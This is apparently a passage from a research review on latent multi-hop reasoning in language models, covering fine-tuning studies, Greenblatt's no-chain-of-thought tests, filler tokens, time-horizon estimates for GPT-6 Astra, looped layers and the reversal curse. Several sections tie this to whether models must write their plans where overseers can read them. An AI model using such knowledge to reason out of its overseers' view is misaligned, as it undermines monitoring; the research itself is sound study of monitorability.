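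Other results suggest that a model can know real facts and still fail to combine them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their reasoning mode off. When the prompt supplied the facts, with invented names and mixed with decoys, the models correctly answered at least 94 per cent of questions with up to three hops. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions, although they knew every fact involved. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* found that a model's ability to recall a fact was a weaker predictor of whether it could use the fact in new inferences than whether a simple linear function could read the fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The linear test still predicted later use after controlling for how often the fact's subject appeared in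 text.

Balesni and colleagues argued both that fine-tuned facts resemble pretrained ones and that fine-tuning experiments can mislead. These findings help reconcile the two claims. Both kinds of fact can be easy to recall and hard to combine, but facts learned by fine-tuning on a few sentences are harder to combine. Pretraining presents Latvia in many roles, such as a place people come from, a member of alliances, and a country with a language and a capital, while an edit sentence only trains the model to produce "Latvia" after a particular person's name.

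In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) give a rival account of which internal state is missing. They found that models memorise new facts well before they can reason with them. They patched states between all pairs of layers at successive points in fine-tuning, and the results suggest that the usable information exists inside the model but does not reach the layers that compute with it. They therefore trained the middle layers to resemble the later ones, where the new fact is stored, which nearly doubled a Qwen model's accuracy on chained questions.

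In Shi's tests, the same method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 23 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. Shi attributes this to the method copying a state suited to producing the answer into the middle layers. But the comparison may be unfair, because after training with this method Llama could answer only 7 per cent of the unrelated questions it had previously got right, which suggests that the settings were poorly suited to the task. In both accounts, the layer matters, but they differ on whether moving the stored fact to an earlier layer is enough.

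### Two invented facts remain untested

Shi's explanation does not yet cover Russ and Hay, because in every experiment the bridge was something the model knew before fine-tuning, such as a country or an author. The paper limits its diagnosis to such cases. LEGIBLE also depends on the model already knowing the bridge, because its target is the original model's state when it reads the bridge's name. The original model knows "Hay" as dried grass, and nothing in its state when it reads that word leads to Showing.

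In some of Shi's test cases both facts were new, and LEGIBLE got 85 to 89 per cent of these right. But the bridge was still a real entity, and the answer was a word from the edit. Shi trained a separate set of added parameters for each case, so a model could have scored well by repeating the last thing it had learned. In the experiment with invented marriages, repeating a learned city would not have helped, because the model had learned hundreds of them.

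### Training on "A is A"

Researchers who study invented bridges have mostly worked with small models trained from scratch. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) addresses the same mismatch between output and input. Suppose a model learns only that a leads to b and that b leads to c. Nothing in this training requires the model to treat b as the same thing when it is an output and when it is an input, so it can learn both facts with unrelated internal features. The paper's remedy is to add training examples, called an *identity bridge*, in which the input b has the output b.

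Lin and colleagues proved that this works in a very simple network. It has one layer and adds up a row of scores for each token in the question. They judge an answer y to a question X by its margin,

q(X, y) = min over y′ ≠ y of [f(X)_y − f(X)_y′],

where f(X)_y is the score of y. A positive margin means that the right answer beats every other. With identity examples, and with enough entities and a single type of first fact, the margin is positive for every two-hop question. Without them it is negative for every one. Both results describe the solution that training approaches in the long run.

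The proof relies on the fact that this kind of training tends to find solutions that reuse the same patterns. The identity example gives the row for b a high score for b, and the second fact gives it a high score for c. The row for a also needs a high score for b. The simplest solution copies much of b's pattern into a's row, including the high score for c. When the question asks for something in the same category as c, c scores highest in that category.

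The network therefore answers correctly without taking two steps, using a direct association between a and c that Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. The shortcut becomes less reliable as the task grows. Transformers in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma were almost perfect with one type of first fact, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of types rose to nine. In GPT-2, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, starting with smaller weights or penalising large ones recovered much of the lost accuracy. This also brought the state after the first fact closer to the state for b itself.

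Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, arrived at the identity bridge by studying analogy. If a and a′ share a property b, and a′ also has the property c, a model may infer that a has c too. When a′ is b itself, this analogy becomes a two-hop question, and the premise that a′ has the property b becomes the identity example "b is b". They analysed a simplified transformer block whose attention also learns. Training reaches zero error with high probability when identity examples are included, but without them the error is 1 − 1/N for N possible answers, the same as random guessing. In experiments, GPT-2 answered 99.7 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when trained with the examples and none when trained without them. The similarity between its internal features for a and b was 0.96 with the examples and 0.02 without them, where 1 is the maximum.

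Xu and colleagues call identity bridges necessary, but only within their simplified setting. Ordinary text rarely states that Latvia is Latvia, yet pretrained models can combine facts about Latvia. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies the bridge indirectly, because text is full of repetition. As evidence, they asked checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, to repeat a given bridge word, and the checkpoints repeated it with consistently high accuracy.

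This is weak evidence for the kind of bridge the theory needs, because a transformer can repeat a word by copying it from the prompt, even if its internal state for "the country of her citizenship" does not resemble its state for "Latvia". Shi's fine-tuned models surely could have repeated "Latvia" too, yet their bridges did not match their state for that word. The original experiment also gives reason for doubt. Its answer to "In which city was Hay born?" was the full sentence "Hay was born in Showing", so training already involved repeating "Hay" from the question, in many wordings. That is similar to training on identity examples, but it did not enable the models to combine the facts.

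Lin and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in pretrained models fine-tuned on single facts. They used prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which skips the author. Where a model had answered the full two-hop question correctly, these prompts also tended to raise the probability of the right city. Some correct answers may therefore rest on a direct link between the subject and the answer. But many correct answers from models trained with LEGIBLE did depend on the middle step, since accuracy fell from just over 50 per cent to between 12 and 31 per cent when Shi put the old entity back into the bridge.

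### Exposure to combined facts

A different explanation is that models learn to combine facts about a person only if the training text already does so. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy in the same group. For one group, the pretraining text also combined facts, for instance by giving the birthday of someone's friend, while for a held-out group it contained only separate facts. They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about some of the people in the first group.

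Without any combined text, the models recalled 97 per cent of single facts about held-out people but scored about 1 per cent on two-hop questions. The team tried nine ways of adding combined text, varying whether it used ordinary sentences or structured triples and whether it named the friend. For people in the first group who had been left out of fine-tuning, the best mixture reached 76 per cent. Text that always named the friend scored only 2 per cent by itself, while triples that left the friend unnamed reached 71 per cent. On the held-out group, every mixture scored 1 or 2 per cent. A Llama-style model of similar size showed the same pattern.

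Karmim and colleagues conclude that models must be exposed to combined facts in pretraining to do this kind of reasoning. Even the 76 per cent may overstate what the models learned, since the added text may have supplied some of the combined facts directly. The team thinks the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance for everyone.

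The condition is too strong as a general rule, because Llama answered some questions about the fictional people in the mixed experiment even though no text combined facts about them. The general skill of combining facts may be missing from models as small as GPT-2. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began, reports that this skill emerges late in pretraining. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a simple two-hop question about birth years, even with all the facts in the prompt.

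In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two facts separately, which Karmim and colleagues did not. They trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts, some of which also appeared in two-hop training questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when both facts had appeared in the two-hop training. After longer training, it could also answer when the first fact had appeared only on its own. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed however long it was trained.

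Facts learned by fine-tuning are hard to combine because the upper layers don't learn to look up a fact that appears only on its own. When the model processes a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact from there. Measurements fit this account. A linear function predicted the final layer from layer 5 almost perfectly on single facts, but did much worse on two-hop questions.

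Zhang and colleagues substantially improved accuracy on the failing questions by training the upper layers on the isolated facts again, this time presented as internal states instead of words. They also built a *looped* model, which passes its output states through the same layers a second time. The layers that had learned to look up a fact from a word could then also look it up from the bridge, and the model succeeded on all four combinations of facts.

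Shi finds a faulty bridge and an intact second look-up, while Zhang and colleagues find a good bridge and a faulty second look-up. These findings are compatible because the experiments damaged different parts of the chain. Shi's second facts came from pretraining, where the model had met them in many contexts, while the second facts that failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had appeared only in isolation. The question about Russ's spouse may suffer from both faults, which would explain why it is harder than the mixed questions. The result for isolated second facts has exceptions in pretrained models, however. Zhang and colleagues would predict failure when an invented fact comes second, but Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7b invented mayors of real cities and found that it could often use them in that position.

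### Real names and invented names

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, varied how familiar the names were across three sets of 100 chains, each chain linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city. The first set used invented people and cities, the second invented people and real cities, and the third real people and cities in false combinations, such as Barack Obama married to Madonna. If the only problem were that the spouse linking the two facts was unfamiliar, the third set should have been much easier.

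This is hard to judge because the main tests did not put both facts into one model by ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained a separate *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, for each kind of fact, then combined the adapters and prompted the model to write out its reasoning. Accuracy stayed below 10 per cent in all three sets, so using real names did not make the combination work. Familiarity mattered more when both adapters were also trained on worked examples of two-step reasoning about other people. Qwen2.5-14B then reached 94 per cent when the test used real names, and models did much worse with invented ones.

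This is evidence that familiar names help a model to reason in writing with facts from separate adapters, but we can infer little from it about latent reasoning. A side comparison by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to latent reasoning. They trained single adapters on both kinds of fact. The models scored between 0 and 3 per cent when everything was invented, and the five smaller models scored between 3 and 9 per cent when the people were invented but the cities were real. However, only the final answer was familiar in this comparison, and real cities may be easier to guess.

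### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In all of these accounts, a model can have both facts but lack the link between them. In most, the cause is a mismatch between the state the first look-up produces and the state the second requires. The accounts differ on which look-up is at fault and what kind of training would fix the problem.

Patching could settle the first issue for Russ and Hay. Researchers would teach a pretrained model both facts, record its internal state as it reads "This is about Hay", and insert that state at the end of "Russ's spouse" in the two-hop question. If inserting it in the middle layers made the model answer "Showing", the second look-up would work and Shi's explanation would extend to invented bridges. If the insertion worked only in the first few layers, or not at all, the later layers could not use Hay's birthplace, as Zhang and colleagues would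 expect.

Changing the training data would test the role of exposure. Suppose Hay also employs a second invented person, and the training data include a two-hop question about where that person's employer was born. The model has then seen Hay's birthplace used as a second fact, but has still seen Russ only in a single fact. Zhang and colleagues' results predict that the model can now answer the question about Russ, while the condition proposed by Karmim and colleagues predicts that it cannot. A comparison group would be trained on the same number of extra sentences about Hay, none of which combine facts. If that group improved just as much, the original failure would be due to too little familiarity with Hay.

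## Answering multi-step questions without written reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Questions about real-world facts avoid the problems that come with fine-tuning, but a model may answer them from memory or by guessing. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that reasons has to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" could give the right answer without using the year.

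Their dataset, SOCRATES, leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model could guess, for example because one answer is much more common than the others. The best models still combined facts they knew in about 80 per cent of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only about 5 per cent when it was a year. So some latent two-hop reasoning existed in 2024, but it could look strong or almost absent depending on the kind of bridge a test used. Inside the models, the team found a representation of the bridge more often for the kinds of question that the models answered well.

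### Chains of facts joined by numbers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a dataset whose answers are even less likely to be memorised. Most of the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which he published in January 2026, use a number to connect two unrelated subjects. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A model has to recall that the number is 37 and then recall who won in 1937. Few documents, if any, mention both rubidium and that writer. Some three-hop questions then ask for the day of the month on which a prizewinner was born.

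Greenblatt chose the question types so that a model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. He applied the same rule to the intermediate steps. He also avoided phrases that almost name the bridge. "The 17th US president", for instance, so often appears with Andrew Johnson's name that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him, which makes a two-hop question more like a one-hop question. As a positive control, he tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the single facts, and it got 99.7 per cent right. When it could reason in writing, it got 96.8 per cent of the full questions right.

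Without written reasoning, GPT-4 (2023) answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 (2025) scored 31 and 7 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from later that year, scored 60 and 34 per cent. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. This drop is steeper than the one from two hops to three, where Gemini's score fell by a little under half. Another fall of the same proportion would have left it with about 19 per cent. One possible reason is that a model runs out of layers after a certain number of successive look-ups, though the four-hop questions also combine different kinds of fact.

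Two of Greenblatt's other tests help show where the difficulty lies. In one, he put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt, so Opus 4.5 only had to match entries. When he also repeated the problem and the tables, it correctly answered every question with two or three hops and more than 75 per cent of those with four. In the other, models had to add up the answers to several separate questions, such as the ages at which composers died. They did better at this than at the same number of successive hops. For sums of six numbers, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total three times out of four, although half of the totals were above 288. Models can therefore follow a chain when the facts are in the prompt, and can recall several facts at once, but they have more trouble when each fact they recall depends on the one before.

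Better reasoning may not explain all of the improvement since GPT-4. Greenblatt reports his controls only for Opus 4.5, so GPT-4 may have missed some questions because it did not know a Nobel laureate or an Oscar winner. He also tried a version with only questions about chemical elements and the order in which US states joined the union, facts he expected models to know better. Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53, nearly closing the gap between them. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini being much better at recalling facts about award winners.

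### Why meaningless text raises the score

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depend on an addition to the prompt. Greenblatt wrote out the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, before the model answered. These *filler tokens* contain no information about the question, but they raised Gemini's score from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop ones. Opus 4's score rose from 17 to 31 per cent on two-hop questions and from 5 to 7 per cent on three-hop ones.

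A transformer computes internal states for every token in its prompt, so extra tokens give it more places to work on the question before it answers. It can do more work in parallel, but it can't take more steps in a row because the number of layers stays the same. One reader of the post objected that 60 per cent with filler is not really the score for a single pass through the network. Greenblatt replied that the extra text is fixed and irrelevant, so the model still does all of its reasoning without writing it out. He also thinks the higher figure is more relevant to safety, since a model in practical use usually has plenty of other text in its context that could serve the same purpose.

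Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) had studied the effect in more detail, using 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to reply with only the number. Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of the problems without filler and 51 per cent with it. The content of the filler hardly mattered, as rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. Repeating the problem five times also gave 51 per cent.

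Describing the filler to Opus 4.5 in a different way made almost no difference, which suggests that the extra text doesn't help merely by signalling to the model that it should try harder. That explanation was plausible because scores often shift with small changes in a prompt. The gains on multi-hop questions also make it less likely that filler helps only with arithmetic, a possibility Greenblatt allowed. The maths problems contain a lot of arithmetic, but the multi-hop questions need little beyond adding a number to 1900.

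Older models did not benefit from filler. On generated arithmetic problems, GPT-4o scored 15.0 per cent without it and 14.2 per cent with it, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely changed. The earliest model with a measurable gain from filler or repetition was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. A researcher who leaves out filler will therefore measure older models fairly but underrate many newer ones, which makes progress look slower than it is. However, no single setting is best for every model. On the arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53 to 68 per cent when the prompt repeated the problem ten times, but fell to 32 per cent with filler.

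### Testing a model that cannot stop reasoning

Gemini 3 Pro was harder to test because Google does not let users turn off its reasoning mode. Greenblatt got around this by sending requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and writing the beginning of Gemini's reply himself. The model then usually continued with the answer. He also put 20 solved examples in the prompt, which made it reason much less often. He counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong.

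This could make Gemini look worse than it is. A model trained to reason before answering may do badly when someone else has begun its reply, and some of the replies that Greenblatt marked wrong may have contained the right answer. Something like this could explain Gemini's drop on arithmetic with filler, since he noticed that some prompts made it reason far more often.

The scores could also have been too high. If Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter failed to pass the reasoning on, answers worked out in writing would have been counted as answers given without it. Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 per cent. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for hidden steps, and raising the limit did not change the scores much. Gemini also stayed near chance on four-hop questions, which should have been easy with hidden reasoning,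 since Opus 4.5 got more than 95 per cent of them right when it could write out its steps. The four-hop result is the most persuasive evidence, because hidden reasoning should have helped most on the hardest questions.

### Leo Gao's forecast

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he posted two questions about this on the prediction market Manifold. One asked whether, by 2026, a model could add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death without writing anything first. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 of Greenblatt's attempts. The other, harder question asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro was right 20 per cent of the time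 without filler and 80 per cent with it.

Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong on both counts, though he thought the market's rules probably did not allow the solved examples he needed to keep Gemini from reasoning. A single question is also weak evidence of a general ability. When Greenblatt generated a set of questions similar to the harder one, Gemini answered 36 per cent correctly and Opus 4.5 answered 7 per cent. Someone who had looked only at Gao's question could have rated Gemini twice as highly as these results justify, or concluded that Opus 4.5 could not answer such questions at all.

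### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

Counting hops works only for questions that consist of separate look-ups. To compare models on other problems, researchers use a *time horizon*, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model gets right 50% of the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes for maths problems that it had to answer immediately, and found that the figure had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times.

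A larger group extended this work in 2026. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that cover maths, coding, knowledge and other areas. For some questions the team had records of how long people take with a calculator, pencil and paper, or ran small trials to find out. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 for an estimate. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

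P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·log t + b))

Here P(t) is the probability that the model solves a task that takes a person time t. The number a is negative because longer tasks are harder. The horizon is the time t = e^(−b/a), at which P(t) equals one half.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, and the team projected that they would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. To check the trend without relying on human times, the team also rated each question by the fewest tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, needed to solve it in writing. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and horizons measured this way doubled at a similar rate, every 437 days.

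These numbers could be too high or too low. Some questions test recall of facts, so a model can answer them from memory instead of reasoning. But models trained to reason at length are not usually asked for an instant answer, and a better prompt might have improved their results. Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on the reasoning a model can do without writing it out. The figures are also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.5 that runs from under one minute to 62 minutes.

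### A model that outgrew the test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, five months after the data behind that projection ended. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, tested the model on the 37 benchmarks that do not involve long exchanges. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, and its scores averaged 19.5 percentage points higher.

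| Accuracy without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Stories about false beliefs | 59% | 99% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crossword clues | 14% | 24% |
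| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, is hard to estimate because the model scored at least 98 per cent on ten benchmarks. Near-perfect scores show that the horizon is longer than a benchmark's tasks, but not how much longer. The standard calculation, on the 31 benchmarks with short answers, gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the team repeated it on thousands of random resamples of the data, the median estimate was 7.2 hours, and the confidence interval started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

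The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their own best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter asked what justified the assumption, since Astra's actual results did not imply it. The reply was that the fitted curve means little when so many benchmarks are saturated, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would be very surprising if it could do a 32-hour task without written reasoning.

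That is reasonable, but the upper end of the range comes mostly from the assumption. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, it rises to 219 hours, but the lower end stayed between 6 and 13 minutes whatever the team assumed. Even the lower end only suggests an improvement over GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5's own interval reaches 62 minutes and the team gave Astra a different prompt that was better at preventing written reasoning. The increase in scores on the same questions is stronger evidence of a real jump than the difference between the two horizons.

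Other ways of summarising the data give lower estimates. On the 16 benchmarks where Astra's results still allowed a separate estimate, its horizon ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours and was typically 2 to 3 minutes, no better than the overall figure for GPT-5.5. This comparison is biased against Astra because it leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra did best. But if success has to be 80 per cent likely instead of 50, the horizon is only 1 to 2 minutes, with or without the imaginary benchmarks. Filler tokens also helped less consistently than in Greenblatt's tests. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 points, while counting to 10 lowered its score on a test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.

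The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made a separate estimate using only maths competition problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which could have inflated its figure.

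### Questions written after the release

Rohan Subramani's best guess was also contamination, because he found it hard to see how Astra could have improved so much. To test this, he wrote many new multi-hop questions. He ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave 540 replies per model. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

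One question asked for the best-known physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly every time, while Sol never did. Another version described sake only as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right 5 per cent of the time.

Another set of questions shows where Astra begins to fail. The simplest version takes three steps. The model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each of the other three versions adds a step by replacing a name with a description. Belgrade becomes the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, then the Danube becomes the longest river through Ulm, and then Ulm becomes the city where Einstein was born.

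| Where the question starts | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's city of birth | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 or 50 attempts, so the difference between 70 and 62 per cent may be chance. Guessing is also easier here than in Greenblatt's dataset, because most surnames have between four and ten letters and a model that guessed a plausible length would sometimes name the right element. Astra's 20 per cent on the longest version may therefore be partly luck, but its results on the middle two versions are too high to be explained by guessing. Subramani concluded that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. He no longer strongly suspected contamination, since Astra could not have seen questions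 he had just made up.

He also noticed that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong, far below Astra's estimated horizon. Human time is a rough guide to how hard a problem is to solve without written reasoning, because a long maths problem may contain many calculations that a network can do in parallel, whereas each hop in a chain depends on the one before.

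### Looped layers or a better model

There is no agreement on why Astra is so much better at this. Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses *recurrent depth*. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes this as a more efficient design that leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised The Information's report as alarmist and said that the company had limited the extent of the recurrence.

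A model with recurrent depth is a looped model, like the small one that Zhang and colleagues built. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (2026) explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. The model runs through its layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers of computation in succession. The second pass takes as much computation as 22 new layers would, but it needs no extra memory for parameters.

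Looping could help with multi-hop questions in particular, as Zhang and colleagues found, because a second pass takes the bridge back to the early layers, where the next look-up can happen. Subramani makes a similar argument about Astra and adds that a looped model can pass far more information from one round to the next than it could by writing a single word.

Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is the longest series of operations that must happen one after another to produce a token. If Astra has at most twice GPT-4's depth, depth alone seems unlikely to explain an increase in the horizon from 3.6 minutes to 30.9. On this view, Astra gets further before it has to write anything down because it is more capable.

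Raschka largely agrees. He thinks Astra very likely uses some looping, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He credits most of Astra's success to better training methods and data. Astra's very large gains on tests where it can reason in writing support this view, including a rise from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Earlier results also support him. Silent reasoning had been improving for years before anyone reported looping in a leading model, and scale clearly matters, since models pretrained at 8 billion parameters could not reliably beat guessing on a simple two-hop question.

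Subramani finds this unsatisfying, because "more intelligent" does not explain what inside the model lets it retrieve more facts in a row. He is right that a mechanism is missing, but OpenAI's limit on depth is less of an obstacle to his theory than it seems. Going from two or three hops to four or five is at most a 2.5-fold increase, which a modest increase in depth could produce. The time horizon has risen much more, but minutes of human work need not grow in proportion to the number of successive steps.

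Experiments on smaller models give looping some support. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, which found that reusing layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step maths problems. In another, *SMELT* (2026), looped models needed 7 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text equally well, a useful but modest reduction. To settle the matter for Astra, OpenAI would have to train two models, one looped and one not, on the same data with the same amount of computation, and compare how many hops each can manage without written reasoning.

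### How much a model still has to write down

Whatever the cause, Astra's results show that language models don't always have to write out the link between two facts. The evidence that they did came mainly from tests on facts that experimenters had taught by fine-tuning. With facts learned in pretraining, models were already starting to manage without writing out the link in 2024, at least when the two facts were linked by a country. Astra can follow chains about twice as long as the one that had seemed impossible.

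The more general argument, that sufficiently long reasoning has to appear in text, rests on the kind of limit that Merrill and Sabharwal proved for networks with a fixed number of layers, not on those experiments. A network that loops through its layers a fixed number of times is limited too. But the argument does not establish how long is too long, and looping could make the limit adjustable. Raschka describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters whose operator can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops without retraining it. Its scores on maths and coding problems kept improving with more loops after its score on a simpler test had levelled off.

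Astra still does poorly on some tasks when it has to answer at once. It solves fewer than a third of the sudoku puzzles and about one in seven of the KenKen puzzles. Subramani also gave Astra and Sol a message in a letter code, along with one solved example, and neither decoded it in 20 attempts.

Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes' worth of silent reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction, but probably not for a complicated long-term plan. They wrote that 25 minutes' worth would allow much more, and they expected models to reach that level by 2030. The best guess for Astra, 15 to 40 minutes, already includes that level. Even the bottom of the wider range, 8 minutes, is more than they had projected for 2028. Anyone who argues that a model must write down its plans therefore needs to measure each new model on tasks long enough for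 it to fail.

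## The reversal curse: learning "A is B" without "B is A"

A language model that has learned "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B, a failure called the reversal curse. Balesni, Korbak and Evans helped produce the first clear demonstration, which, as with Russ and Hay, came from fine-tuning models on invented facts. The curse also affects facts learned in pretraining, and leading models of 2025 still showed a mild form of it.

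### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They put 30 facts into each of three groups. The training text always gave the name first in one group and the description first in another. The third group had both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such statements work both ways. Each statement had 30 wordings, for a total of 3,600 documents. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes and tested them with new wordings.

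| Accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model | Question in the trained order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained with the description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

The team tried a Llama model, other training settings and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, but accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero. They also trained Llama models on instructions, such as one to answer a question about a favourite childhood book with "Charlotte's Web". The models followed more than 80 per cent of these instructions when the question came first in the training text, and fewer than 7 per cent when the answer came first.

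A model could have learned a link between description and name that was too weak to affect its accuracy, so the team also compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random one. Statistical tests found no difference in any of the 12 training runs, three at each of the four model sizes.

### The same failure in pretrained models

Berglund and colleagues then asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child for 33 per cent of those pairs, even with ten tries at each. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the gap is wider than the difference between 79 and 33 per cent.

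The team called this evidence tentative, since they did not know what text GPT-4 had learned from. OpenAI may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Such training cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama models without it were also much better at naming the parent than the child. One author later agreed that Cruise was a poor example, as his mother goes by several names.

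Grosse and colleagues (2023) provided more direct evidence about pretraining by using *influence functions*, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a given document were added to its training data. They studied pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters and prompts such as "The first President of the United States was". Documents that mentioned the presidency before naming George Washington had far more influence on the answer than documents that named him first, which seemed to help only by making his name more likely in general. They found the same pattern in translation from English to Mandarin. The method relies on a series of approximations, and the models were private, but Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models they trained from scratch completely failed to reverse facts.

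A fact that pretraining presents in only one order seems to stay hard to reverse, so the reversal curse is not just a side effect of fine-tuning. The two-hop failure, by contrast, became much milder when one of the two facts came from pretraining.

### Why a fact in the prompt is easy to reverse

The GPT-3 models could work out that "B is A" follows from "A is B" when "A is B" was in the prompt. After three worked examples, even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, reversed at least 96 per cent of the statements, and the others reversed all of them.

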